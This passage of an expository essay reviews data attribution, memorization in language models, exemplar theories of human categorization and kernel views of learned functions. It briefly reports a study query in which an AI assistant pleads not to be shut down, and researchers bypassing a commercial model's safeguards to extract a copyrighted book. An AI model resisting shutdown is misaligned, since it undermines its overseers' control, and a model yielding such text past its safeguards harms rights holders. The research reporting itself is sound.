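Ilyas and Engstrom tested it by removing random sets of 1 percent of the data. For an image classifier, the predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. The predictions became less accurate with larger removals, because the effects of many examples don't simply add up. Each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model once. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the compute needed for large numbers of queries by measuring combinations of them together.

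Training a language model from scratch is harder to trace than fine-tuning. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 86 and 152 million parameters on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. Over the smaller model's full run of 30,518 steps, the calculation overflowed for 44.7 percent of the text blocks. Limiting the size of the derivatives prevented the overflow, but the scores then correlated only 0.17 to 0.22 with the results of retraining. Over stretches of 100 steps in the larger model, the correlation was 0.86 to 0.99.

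Even the accurate scores did not carry over to other runs. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks after changing the random seed, the batch size or the optimizer, the correlation between the rankings was at most 0.09. In these models, a block's importance seems to have depended mostly on the training run. If each answer came from particular stored passages, one would expect the same passages to matter in every run.

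The type of text mattered much more consistently. The test problems required adding and then multiplying, an order that never occurred in the arithmetic training data. The model solved 0 of 200 problems when all the worked examples were removed from one stage of training, compared with 148 when the same amount of text was removed at random. It solved 126 when isolated facts, such as 88 × 2 = 176, were removed. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so part of their effect may come from teaching the format rather than the arithmetic.

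### How concentrated is influence?

Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the most influential 1 percent of the sequences they searched accounted for 12 to 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. The influence was spread very unevenly, but 1 percent of 5 million sequences is still 50,000. The influence percentages are rough because they leave out sequences with negative influence.

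The size of the individual scores is more informative. A score of 1 means that adding another copy of the sequence to the training data would multiply the probability of the whole response by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and no sequence scored above 1 for any of the eight queries plotted. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the model had learned each of these responses from many examples.

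The influential passages resembled the query in different ways depending on the model's size. In one query, an AI assistant asked not to be shut down, saying it would prefer to "continue existing". For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 passages shared short strings of words with the response but had little to do with its meaning. One was about a government coalition with "no right to continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a science fiction scene in which a computer pleads with its crew to stay, and another described a man struggling to survive in a desert. The resemblance seems to have been much more abstract for the larger model.

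Word order still placed a surprising limit on a training sentence's influence. Grosse and colleagues invented a fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and calculated how much various training sentences would help a model complete it. Rewordings helped as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the influence was much lower, and deleting the rest of the sentence made essentially no further difference. Influence functions describe only small changes to a finished model, so full training might overcome this limit.

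### Facts and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared the documents behind factual answers with those behind mathematical reasoning. They ranked 5 million training documents by their estimated influence on two models, using 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions for each. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic, slopes of lines and simple equations. They then searched the top 500 documents for the answers:

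| Questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 7.4% | 0% |

The difference isn't only due to missing text. For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found answers to individual steps in the 5 million documents, but only in documents ranked outside the top 500. Explanations of the method did rank highly for the slope questions. Documents giving the formula for a slope, in mathematics or code, were in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that had different numbers, whereas most factual questions depended on separate sets of documents.

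Individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning than on recall, but in the larger model, a greater share of the positive influence on reasoning came from the top-ranked documents. This does not fit a simple contrast between broad reasoning and narrow recall. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may have to see a fact many times to memorize it, which would spread the influence on recall over more documents. They searched only a sample of the training text, so they could have missed rare documents that contained the answers, but they consider this unlikely because the documents they did find were clearly relevant. When they checked their work by removing data and retraining, they did so for fine-tuning, not the original training.

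More recent experiments suggest that factual answers also depend on more than the sentences that state the fact. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (*Under the Influence*, 2026) trained a small model on Wikipedia and identified facts it had learned, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. They removed the sentences that named both parts of a fact, along with many that named only one, and trained a new model on the remaining text. Accuracy on facts with enough support in the text fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 percent. The filter may have missed sentences that used other names, and the questions were multiple choice, so the model could sometimes have guessed the answer from how common each option was.

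For the facts that did disappear, Sindlinger and colleagues checked which sentences an influence function ranked in the top 10. Of these sentences, 19 percent named both parts of the fact and 66 percent named just one. This could mean the model drew on loose associations, or that the estimates were wrong. An earlier method, from *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), can search the entire training text of an 8-billion-parameter model, but Sindlinger and colleagues note that it was worse than a keyword search at finding text that states a given fact.

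Retraining experiments provide stronger evidence for grammar. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 15 grammatical phenomena in models with 67 million parameters. For each construction, they set aside the sentences containing it, then removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5 percent of the training text. Accuracy on that construction fell by a median of 12 percentage points more than after removing 60,000 similar sentences at random. Removing sentences chosen for sharing words with the test reduced accuracy less. The models had therefore learned each construction partly from thousands of sentences that did not contain it, though these often shared some of its structure.

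### Verbatim recall

The clearest case of lookup is a model that reproduces its training text. The standard test prompts the model with the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from the training data and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. This can miss slightly altered copies. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that, for one passage, the probability of an exact copy was 0 but the probability of a version within five small edits was 0.86.

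In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, even in part, but Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from the book's first few words.

Commercial models can do this too, despite safeguards against it. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026, *Extracting books from production language models*) gave models the opening of a book, repeatedly asked them to continue, and counted only long stretches of nearly exact text. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8 percent of the same Harry Potter book and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8 percent after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. But most of their experiments with eleven copyrighted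 books recovered 10 percent or less.

Larger models recite more of their training text. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk*, the largest Llama 2 model was generally the most likely to reproduce passages, and *The Great Gatsby* was much easier to extract than *Orlando*. Repetition is probably one reason for such differences between books, since famous ones are quoted widely, but these experiments did not vary it. Memorization also depends on how long the model is trained. *TRAP* (2026) describes models as first learning what their examples share, then fitting what is specific to each one if training continues. In some of its test examples, the answer is a person's favorite number, a random four-digit number that appears nowhere in the accompanying text. The model can only memorize this number because no general pattern predicts it.

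*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) uses attribution to give another definition of memorization, as an example's influence on itself, meaning how much the model's prediction for that example changes when training includes it. Pruthi and colleagues gave 10 percent of a set of photographs wrong labels, then used the same idea to find them. When all the photographs were ranked by self-influence, more than 80 percent of the mislabeled ones were in the top fifth. If a photograph of a cat is labeled as a truck, the model can learn that label only from the photograph itself, whereas other cat photographs would help it predict the correct label.

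This definition can disagree with the recitation test. If the training text contains a thousand copies of a speech, removing one copy would hardly affect the model's ability to recite the speech, so each copy has little influence on itself. Recitation shows that a model has stored a text, but not that it depends on any single training example.

### Both kinds of dependence in one model

The same model can complete one text from near-copies in its training data and write another without relying mainly on any single training sequence. When Grosse and colleagues gave their models famous passages to complete, including the Gettysburg Address, the 100 most influential training sequences all contained nearly identical text. In the AI assistant's ordinary responses, they found no clear case of a copied sentence, and no single training sequence had a dominant influence.

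The evidence for recitation is stronger than the evidence that reasoning draws on procedures. General skill at writing English would not produce three quarters of a particular novel, so the weights must contain the text in some form. The evidence about reasoning comes mostly from influence estimates that nobody has checked by retraining a large model. Retraining small models does support the view that predictions depend on many training examples, both for grammar and for the arithmetic problems whose order of operations was new.

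Many answers probably depend on both memorized facts and general skills. To work out how old Lincoln was when he gave the Gettysburg Address, a model needs two dates that it must have memorized and a subtraction that it could have learned from almost any arithmetic text.

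## Do people categorize by comparing with remembered examples?

Long before researchers asked whether language models rely on stored examples, psychologists debated what people retain when they learn a category such as "dog". According to prototype theories, people form a summary of what dogs are typically like and compare new animals with it. According to rule theories, people find a test that dogs pass and other animals fail. According to exemplar models, people remember individual dogs and cats, and they call a new animal a dog if it is more similar to the remembered dogs than to the remembered cats.

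By the 1970s, two findings seemed to favor prototypes. People who had studied variations on a pattern could classify the central pattern, which they had never seen, almost as well as the patterns they had studied. Their accuracy also declined faster for the studied patterns than for the central one. In *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, Medin and Schaffer (1978) argued that a model using only stored examples could account for both findings.

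### The context model

Medin and Schaffer's context model compares two items feature by feature. A feature on which they match contributes a factor of 1, and a feature $j$ on which they differ contributes a factor $s_j$ between 0 and 1. Their overall similarity $S$ is the product of these factors. The probability that a person puts item $x$ in category A is the share of the total similarity that comes from A's examples:

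$$P(A \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} S(x, x_i)}{\sum_{i} S(x, x_i)}.$$

One of their examples uses cards that differ in color, form, size and position, with each feature coded as 1 or 0. Suppose someone has learned six cards, every $s_j$ is 0.3, and the new card is 0101.

| Stored card | Category | Features that differ from 0101 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1111 | A | Color, size | 0.09 |
| 1110 | A | Color, size, position | 0.027 |
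| 0001 | A | Form | 0.3 |
| 0000 | B | Form, position | 0.09 |
| 0011 | B | Form, size | 0.09 |
| 1100 | B | Color, position | 0.09 |

The similarities add up to 0.417 for A and 0.27 for B, so the probability of A is 61 percent. The prototypes, made from the most common value of each feature, are 1111 for A and 0000 for B. The new card differs from each in two features, so a prototype theory that weights all features equally predicts 50 percent. The context model gives A the higher probability because multiplying the factors lets one close match count for more than several moderate ones.

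This also explains why people classify an unseen central pattern so well: it closely resembles many stored examples of its own category and few of the other. Medin and Schaffer treated forgetting as a loss of distinctiveness, which raises every $s_j$. When $s_j$ rises from 0.1 to 0.4 in the example, the equation lowers accuracy from 90 to 66 percent for the studied card 0011, and from 91 to 69 percent for the new card 1000. The difference is in the right direction but small. (The paper's own figures for the studied card, 91 and 63 percent, make it look larger.)

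### An experiment with nine cards

To separate the theories, Medin and Schaffer needed items for which the theories predicted opposite results. In one experiment, 32 adults learned the categories of nine cards by guessing each card's category and hearing whether they were right. The cards varied in color, form, size and number of figures, with each feature coded as 1 or 0. Category A contained 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111, and category B contained 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000.

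The test concerned two of the A cards:

| Card | Features that differ from A's prototype, 1111 | A cards one feature away | B cards one feature away | Correct according to the context model, every $s_j$ = 0.3 | Average errors while learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1110 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 71% | 4.9 |
| 1010 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 85% | 3.3 |

The card 1110 is closer to the prototype than 1010 is, so a prototype theory cannot predict that 1110 is harder, however it weights the features. But participants made more errors on 1110, as the context model predicted. Medin and Schaffer repeated the experiment with schematic faces, which were so hard to tell apart that only 14 of 32 participants learned them all. Those 14 also made fewer errors on face 1010 than on face 1110, and all of them responded faster to 1010 in a later speed test.

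The results after learning were less decisive. When participants in the card experiment classified all 16 possible cards, the difference between the two critical cards was not statistically reliable. Medin and Schaffer also fitted a general model that includes prototype theories. It adds up evidence from separate features, and they gave it an extra term for memory of the studied cards. This model ranked the answers about as accurately as the context model did, with rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.81.

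### Replies from prototype and rule theorists

Many later researchers reused the nine-card design, and this reliance on it drew criticism. *Thirty Categorization Results in Search of a Model* (2000) reanalyzed 30 sets of results from eight articles. It argues that using a few poorly structured items encourages people to memorize them, so the results may not apply to other categories. It also found that exemplar models fitted better only because they reproduced people's better performance on items they had studied, and that other models fitted equally well once they could do the same. Medin (2010) listed similar limits of the early research, which mostly used meaningless figures, two categories and tasks that took less than an hour. In *Tests of an exemplar-memory model of classification learning*, Nosofsky, Sanders and McDaniel used more natural material, testing an exemplar model on people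 who learned to classify pictures of rocks into scientific categories.

Rule theorists can also explain the results for the nine cards. In *Rule-Plus-Exception Model of Classification Learning*, Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley (1994) proposed that people form simple logical rules and remember occasional exceptions. The rule "color 1 means A" is correct for seven of the nine cards, and the exceptions are 0111 and 1100. The difficult card, 1110, follows the rule but differs from the exception 1100 in only one feature, so people might confuse the two. The critical comparison is therefore stronger evidence against simple prototypes than against rules with exceptions.

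Robert Nosofsky is also the best-known defender of exemplar models. In *Exemplar-based accounts of "multiple-system" phenomena in perceptual categorization*, Nosofsky and Johansen showed that a single exemplar model could reproduce many results that other researchers had attributed to rules or prototypes, partly because the model's measure of similarity is adjustable.

### Attention weights as a learned kernel

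In 1986 Nosofsky extended the context model to features that vary continuously, such as size or angle. In a common form of this generalized context model, the similarity of two items is

$$k(x, y) = \exp\left(-\sum_j \alpha_j\, |x_j - y_j|^p\right),$$

where $p$ is 1 or 2. The attention weight $\alpha_j$ determines how much feature $j$ matters. The choice rule is the same as before, with $k$ in place of $S$. For features coded as 0 and 1, each mismatch multiplies the similarity by $e^{-\alpha_j}$, so an attention weight of about 1.2 gives the factor of 0.3 used above.

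With $p = 2$, this is a Gaussian kernel with a separate width for each feature. If the label is 1 for category A and 0 for category B, the choice rule is exactly the Nadaraya–Watson kernel-weighted average. The match doesn't depend on the Gaussian form. Roger Shepard had proposed as a universal law that generalization falls off roughly exponentially with psychological distance. Jäkel, Schölkopf and Wichmann (2008) showed that similarity measures based on this law lead to a dot product between lists of features, which defines a kernel.

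A later exemplar model, John Kruschke's ALCOVE, learns a weight for each example, which makes the score for each category an ordinary kernel machine. These weights let the model give very different outputs for similar items. Suppose two items have a similarity of 0.98 to each other and 1 to themselves, but the model must output 1 for one and −1 for the other. Weights of 50 and −50 achieve this exactly. An exemplar model can therefore overfit the studied items unless something keeps its weights small.

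The attention weights change the kernel. In the six-card example, equal attention gave the new card 0101 a 61 percent probability of belonging to A. If a person attends almost entirely to color, with a factor of 0.01 for color and 0.9 for everything else, the probability drops to 36 percent, close to the one-third share of A cards among the three stored cards of the same color. Attending almost entirely to form gives 65 percent. The memories are the same in each case, but when attention is on a single feature, the model behaves almost as if it followed a rule about that feature.

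Experiments suggest that people's measure of similarity changes with the task. *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization* (Nosofsky, 1989) used people's errors in telling 16 items apart to map how similar the items seemed. The map predicted how people sorted the same items in four categorization tasks, but the predictions were accurate only on the assumption that attention altered the similarities from task to task. In neural network terms, this is a simple form of feature learning. The Recursive Feature Machine can learn how pairs of features matter together as well as how much each one matters.

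### Summaries that contain the examples

In 1990 the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou argued that people's behavior cannot distinguish exemplar models from abstraction models as general classes. An abstraction can preserve as much information as a set of examples, and a person who stores only examples can compute an abstraction from them when needed. Behavior depends on both what people store and how they use it, so a change in one can offset a change in the other.

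In the six-card example, a simple summary of category A records only that each feature has the value 1 on two of the three cards. The set 1111, 1100 and 0011 would give the same summary, so some information has been lost. A fuller summary could also count how often each combination of values occurs, up to all four features together. It would contain everything in the list of cards, so a suitable procedure could compute all the context model's predictions from it.

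Some models fall in between, such as John Anderson's theory that people store clusters of similar examples. *Relation between the Rational Model and the Context Model of Categorization* proves that this theory reduces to the context model in certain cases, where each cluster contains a single example. Experiments can still rule out particular models, as the nine-card experiment ruled out simple prototypes, but ruling out every form of abstraction is much harder.

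### Separate traces and a composite memory

The same ambiguity exists in a widely used model of human memory, MINERVA 2. *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model* (Hintzman, 1986) applied it to concept learning. In the model, every experience leaves its own trace, a list of feature values. A cue activates all the traces at once, each according to its similarity to the cue. The sum of the traces, weighted by their activation, is called the echo. If the traces are distorted versions of one pattern, their distortions tend to cancel out, so the echo can resemble a prototype that was never stored.

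Activation in MINERVA 2 is the cube of similarity. Leaving out constant factors, the echo for a cue $c$ and traces $m_i$ is

$$\text{echo}(c) = \sum_i (m_i \cdot c)^3\, m_i.$$

Kelly, Mewhort and West (2017), in *The memory tesseract*, proved that this is mathematically equivalent to a single composite memory in the form of a fourth-order tensor, a table with four indices. Multiplying out the cube shows why. One can add up the traces before any cue arrives,

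$$T_{jkhl} = \sum_i m_{ij}\, m_{ik}\, m_{ih}\, m_{il},$$

and then compute entry $l$ of the echo as $\sum_{j,k,h} T_{jkhl}\, c_j c_k c_h$.

Suppose the traces are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the cue is (1, 0.5). The dot products are 1.5 and 0.5, and their cubes are 3.375 and 0.125. Weighting the traces by these cubes and adding them gives the echo (3.5, 3.25). In the composite memory, an entry of $T$ is 2 if 2 appears an even number of times among its indices, and 0 otherwise. The first entry of the echo is 2 × (1 + 3 × 0.25) = 3.5, and the second is 2 × (3 × 0.5 + 0.125) = 3.25, so the composite memory gives the same echo as the separate traces.

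For traces with 20 features, the table has 160,000 entries no matter how many experiences it combines. Hopfield's 1982 network combines its patterns in the same way but multiplies two values in each term instead of four. The echo points in the direction in which the energy of Krotov and Hopfield's later networks falls fastest when $F(x) = x^4$.

MINERVA 2's responses therefore cannot show whether it stores separate traces or one table. They also do not determine what the traces are, because reversing every sign in a trace leaves all the echoes unchanged. Jones (2018) discusses similar models of word meaning, in which abstraction arises when a person retrieves stored episodes rather than when they learn the word.

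### Evidence beyond people's choices

Response times can show how people reach an answer. If people checked remembered examples one at a time, they would probably take longer as the number of examples grew, but checking them in parallel wouldn't necessarily take longer. Medin and Schaffer suggested that people may use the first example that comes to mind, which would make the model more plausible for categories with many members.

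Recognition provides another test. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* proposes that people classify an item by comparing its similarity to one category with its similarity to others, but judge whether they have seen it before by its total similarity to all stored examples. Consistent with this, participants in Medin and Schaffer's fourth experiment correctly called an unseen card new 38 percent of the time when it closely resembled two studied cards, but only 24 percent when it closely resembled four.

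New items can best show whether people use a rule or remembered examples when the two imply different answers. *Exemplar effects in the context of a categorization rule* reports that similarity to studied items can influence people even when a rule is available. This influence seems to require a close perceptual match between old and new items. Items unlike anything studied are also informative, because a rule can still apply to them. Nosofsky's home page lists a 2022 paper on such cases, which offers an account that combines exemplars with logical rules.

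Brain recordings could add evidence that behavior cannot. If activity associated with a particular remembered item reappeared whenever a person classified something similar, that would favor retrieval of individual examples. It would not settle how the brain stores those examples, because a composite memory can also return a single item. Kelly and colleagues showed that neurons could implement MINERVA 2, but not that the brain does so.

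### Rules and examples in transformers

Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, tested transformers on a task adapted from *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021). Each item has two features, the first either A or B and the second either X or W. The model sees AX and AW with one label and BW with another, and must then label the new combination BX. A rule based on the first feature alone gives BX the same label as BW. But BX shares one feature with AX and one with BW, so a model that compares items on both features should split its answers evenly between the two labels.

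Small transformers that had learned the items during training always followed the rule. When the items appeared only in the prompt, the models' answers were evenly split. The models therefore generalized like exemplar models from examples in the prompt, and like rule followers from information in their weights. On the lookup reading, which concerns examples stored during training, we would expect them to compare with examples when using their weights too.

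However, the test measures which features matter and doesn't show what the model has stored. An exemplar model that puts all its attention on the first feature also follows the rule, because it treats BX as identical to BW and completely unlike AX. The result for the weights rules out comparing examples by giving both features equal importance, but not comparing them by a learned measure of similarity.

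Language models trained on ordinary text gave a different result when the examples were in the prompt. Chan and colleagues used words for shapes and colors as the features and nonsense words as the labels. A model with 70 billion parameters was partly rule-based, one with 7 billion was less so, and one with 1 billion behaved almost exactly like an exemplar model. Making the small transformers larger did not make them more rule-based, but training them on prompts that required a rule did. Chan and colleagues suggest that language contains rule-like patterns that only larger models pick up.

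Later work makes it harder to associate weights with rules and prompts with examples. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave pretrained models the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. Overall, the models generalized more flexibly from the prompt. Fine-tuned models improved when their training data also included inferences that models had made from prompts. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning worked better than prompting when models learned an artificial language and were tested on new strings from it. Which method generalizes better seems to depend on the task and the model.

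*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) gives stronger evidence that transformers can go beyond ordinary similarity. The task is to predict a cell's next value from its neighborhood, and the answer depends on whether the number of ones is odd or even. Changing one neighbor always reverses the answer, so the closest training cases have the opposite answer. The paper proves that nearest-neighbor and kernel predictors must fail in its setting, and reports that a transformer can still fill in a part of the rule that was missing from its training answers. A learned measure of similarity might also succeed, as it did for modular addition.

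Training can also produce categories before it produces memories of particular sentences. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, trained small transformers on an artificial language with six groups of ten words. A model that guesses uniformly among the 60 words needs about 35.44 bits to encode a six-word sentence, while a model that knows the grammar perfectly needs 20.93. Any further reduction on the training sentences must come from memorizing them. Early in training, the number of bits needed fell toward 20.93 for training sentences and new sentences together. Later, the largest model's number fell below 20.93 for training sentences and rose for new ones.

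It is less clear how full-sized language models represent categories. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) sorted objects into categories using a language model's representations. Comparing objects with prototypes gave the correct category 90.87 percent of the time, and comparing them with examples did so 87.46 percent of the time. The researchers made both comparisons themselves, so the result shows that the representations support either method but doesn't show which one the model uses. According to *LECAT* (2026), how language models acquire category knowledge and learn to apply it flexibly is still underexplored.

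### Similarity and human thought

The idea that people think using remembered cases is much older than the context model. Collier (2005), in *Hume and cognitive science*, finds an exemplar-based theory of general thought in David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*, published in 1739–40. Hume argued against the view that people form abstract ideas. Collier considers Hume's own account of general ideas plausible.

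If exemplar models are right about people, someone who recognizes a dog by its similarity to remembered dogs is still thinking. So we can't conclude that a neural network doesn't think just because it compares inputs with stored cases. We can't conclude that it does think either, since computing a weighted average of two stored numbers involves the same kind of comparison. Block objected that the conversation machine's processing was too elementary for intelligence, but in exemplar models, much of the processing that matters goes into learning which similarities to attend to.

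## Can any learned function be described as a kernel machine or a memory?

Perceptrons, deep networks, attention layers and models of human categorization can all be written as sums of similarities to examples. We may therefore learn little about a system by writing it this way. In a footnote, Mohamadi and colleagues even give a kernel that fits any learned function, which is why their theorem covers only kernels chosen before seeing the data.

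### A kernel machine with one stored example

Let $\Psi$ be the function that a model has learned, however training produced it. Define

$$K(x, x') = \Psi(x)\,\Psi(x').$$

This is symmetric, and for any inputs $x_i$ and numbers $c_i$,

$$\sum_{i,j} c_i c_j\,\Psi(x_i)\Psi(x_j) = \Big(\sum_i c_i \Psi(x_i)\Big)^2 \ge 0,$$

so it is a kernel. Now store any single example $x_1$ for which $\Psi(x_1)$ is not zero, and give it the weight $1/\Psi(x_1)$. The kernel machine's output is $K(x, x_1)/\Psi(x_1) = \Psi(x)$, which is the learned function.

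Suppose the model has learned to square numbers and the stored example is 2. Then $K(x, 2) = 4x^2$ and the weight is 1/4. At input 10, the similarity is 400, and multiplying by the weight gives an output of 100. Storing 3 instead gives a similarity of 900 and a weight of 1/9, so the output is the same. Computing the similarity already requires squaring 10, and the stored number only adds a factor that the weight cancels, so the lookup contributes no information about the answer.

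A function with finitely many possible inputs is just as easy to describe as a memory. Each input is a key, and the function's output for that input is its value. Sharp enough attention over these pairs returns the right output every time. Squaring the whole numbers from 0 to 12 takes 13 pairs. The same pairs work equally well as a description of a program that computes the squares by multiplying and stores no table.

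Any learned function can be described as a kernel machine or a memory, but the description is informative only if something restricts the choice of kernel or stored items.

### What gradient descent can learn

Domingos's theorem is about models trained by gradient descent, which can produce more than memorizers. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves that stochastic gradient descent, using one example at a time, can do almost as well as any efficient learning algorithm, meaning one whose running time and number of examples grow at most polynomially with the length of the input. The proof sets a network's starting weights so that the gradient steps carry out the chosen algorithm. These weights do not depend on the function the network has to learn.

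One such function is the parity of a hidden subset of bits. Each input is a row of 100 bits, labeled by whether the subset contains an odd number of ones. Every labeled row is a linear equation about which bits belong to the subset, so 100 independent rows identify it. An algorithm that solves the equations can then label all $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) possible rows. Because this algorithm and the nearest-neighbor method are both efficient, one suitable network trained by gradient descent can learn the parity rule, and another can imitate the nearest-neighbor method.

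Bell and colleagues' exact formula applies to the finite steps that these networks take. It expresses the outputs of both the equation solver and the nearest-neighbor imitator as sums over training examples, so it cannot exclude rule learning.

Full-batch gradient descent, which averages the gradient over all the data, at first looked weaker. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all rows, so if a network computes the wrong one, the average gradient carries almost no information about which is right. Abbe and Sandon proved that even a tiny amount of noise in the updates then prevents the network from learning the parity. For rows of $n$ bits and large enough $n$, a network of polynomial size trained for fewer than $2^{n/10}$ steps cannot reach an accuracy of $1/2 + 2^{-n/10}$.

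That failure comes from imprecise gradients, not from the kernel form. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) showed that full-batch gradient descent on $m$ examples can also simulate any learning algorithm if it rounds gradients in steps smaller than $1/(8m)$. For a million examples, this takes 23 bits of precision. The limitation disappears with exact arithmetic, which the kernel formulas assume.

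These proofs show that any limit on what ordinary networks learn has to come from something more specific, such as the architecture, the starting weights or the noise. Abbe and Sandon similarly conclude that negative results about deep learning require further constraints. The proofs don't show that ordinary networks learn rules, because nobody trains networks from the starting weights these proofs use.

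### Rocks that compute

Philosophers have faced a similar problem with the claim that a physical system computes something. Hilary Putnam proposed in an early account that a system performs a computation if its physical states can be matched to the computation's states so that the changes correspond. Putnam and John Searle later argued that such matches are so easy to find that, on this account, any sufficiently complex system performs every computation in a very broad class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the example of a rock warming in the morning sun through the temperatures $T$, $T+1$, $T+2$ and $T+3$. If we label the first and third temperatures "0" and the other two "1", the rock computes the sequence 0101, as does a device that alternates between two states.

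The standard reply is that a good description must also constrain what causes each state and what would have happened in other circumstances (counterfactuals). A real switching device in state 0 would go to state 1 at any time of day, but a rock at temperature $T$ in the evening would probably cool down. The rock's temperature also doesn't cause its next temperature, because the sun warms it. The encyclopedia cites Ned Block as an early supporter of the counterfactual requirement. Other proposals favor the match that needs the shortest program to translate physical states into computational ones, or require the physical states to predict the computation's next steps.

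*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) argues on such grounds that Putnam's argument fails. Bishop's rejoinder, *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker claim about a single run of a program on a particular input, for which it doesn't matter what the system would have done with other inputs.

Unlike the rock, the one-example kernel machine gives the right square for every input, including inputs nobody has tried. Its weakness is the stored example. If a model really uses stored examples, removing one should change its answers in the way the description implies. A Gaussian-weighted average of width 1 over the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) meets this condition. Its answer at input 10 is almost 4, and deleting (2, 4) leaves only one stored output, so the answer drops to 2, as the formula implies.

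For the one-parameter model, deleting the second pair's term from the kernel form would lower the output for input 10 from 20 to 4. But the trained model has no such term to delete, and retraining it on the first pair alone gives 20 again. The first pair gets a larger weight in the new training run, so the original sum doesn't predict the effect of removing the second pair, and one has to work out a new sum after retraining.

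Another reply, in Curtis-Trudel's *Computation in Context* (2024), accepts that the matches are easy to find but argues that a claim about what a system computes can still be substantial relative to a particular way of regarding the system. Similarly, although calling a network a kernel machine excludes nothing, the claim that it behaves like a kernel machine with its starting tangent kernel can be false. *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (2021) constructs a problem on which a single gradient step with a two-parameter model can make the error arbitrarily small, while the model's starting tangent kernel can't guarantee a lower error than always predicting zero.

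### What the path kernel adds

The path kernel is far less arbitrary than the one-example kernel $\Psi(x)\Psi(x')$. The architecture, starting weights, data and training method determine it, so nobody can choose it afterward to fit the finished function. It also divides the output among real training examples. With the one-example kernel, one could attribute squaring entirely to 2, to 3, or to a number that never occurred in training.

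Because a network's architecture shapes its path kernel, Guo and colleagues also suggest that designers could give new kernels useful properties of network architectures, such as a convolutional network's insensitivity to where an object appears in an image.

The strongest point in the path kernel's favor is that a version of it yields generalization bounds, which limit how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. Classical bounds for kernel machines use Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of functions can fit random labels. For a kernel chosen in advance and $n$ training examples, this complexity is at most

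$$\frac{B}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n K(x_i, x_i)},$$

where $B$ limits the size of the functions as measured by the kernel.

This formula cannot be used with the one-example kernel, because that kernel is chosen after seeing the data, which the theorem does not allow. The learned function always has size 1 when measured by that kernel. If its outputs lie between −1 and 1, the sum is at most $n$, so the formula would give at most $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.01 for 10,000 examples. This would wrongly imply that every learned function generalizes well, even a table of random labels.

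The path kernel depends on the data too, so a bound has to account for that dependence. *On the optimization and generalization of overparameterized implicit neural networks* (2022) found the Rademacher complexity of the path kernel hard to compute, and instead proved a bound for networks wide enough to stay close to a fixed kernel. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, obtained a bound without that restriction. They use the loss path kernel, which compares the gradients of the loss instead of the gradients of the output:

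$$K_T(z, z') = \int_0^T \nabla \ell(w(t), z) \cdot \nabla \ell(w(t), z')\,dt.$$

Here $z$ is an input together with its correct answer. Under gradient flow on the average training loss, the trained network's loss on $z$ is its starting loss minus the average of $K_T(z, z_i)$ over the training examples. This formula avoids two defects of Domingos's, because its kernel is symmetric and it weights every example equally. But it gives the network's loss rather than its output, and using it requires knowing the correct answer.

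The proof relies on stability. Replacing one of the $n$ training examples changes the final weights only by an amount proportional to $1/n$, so the kernel can't adapt itself freely to the data. For losses between 0 and 1 that vary smoothly with the weights, Chen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap between the expected loss on new data and the training loss is at most

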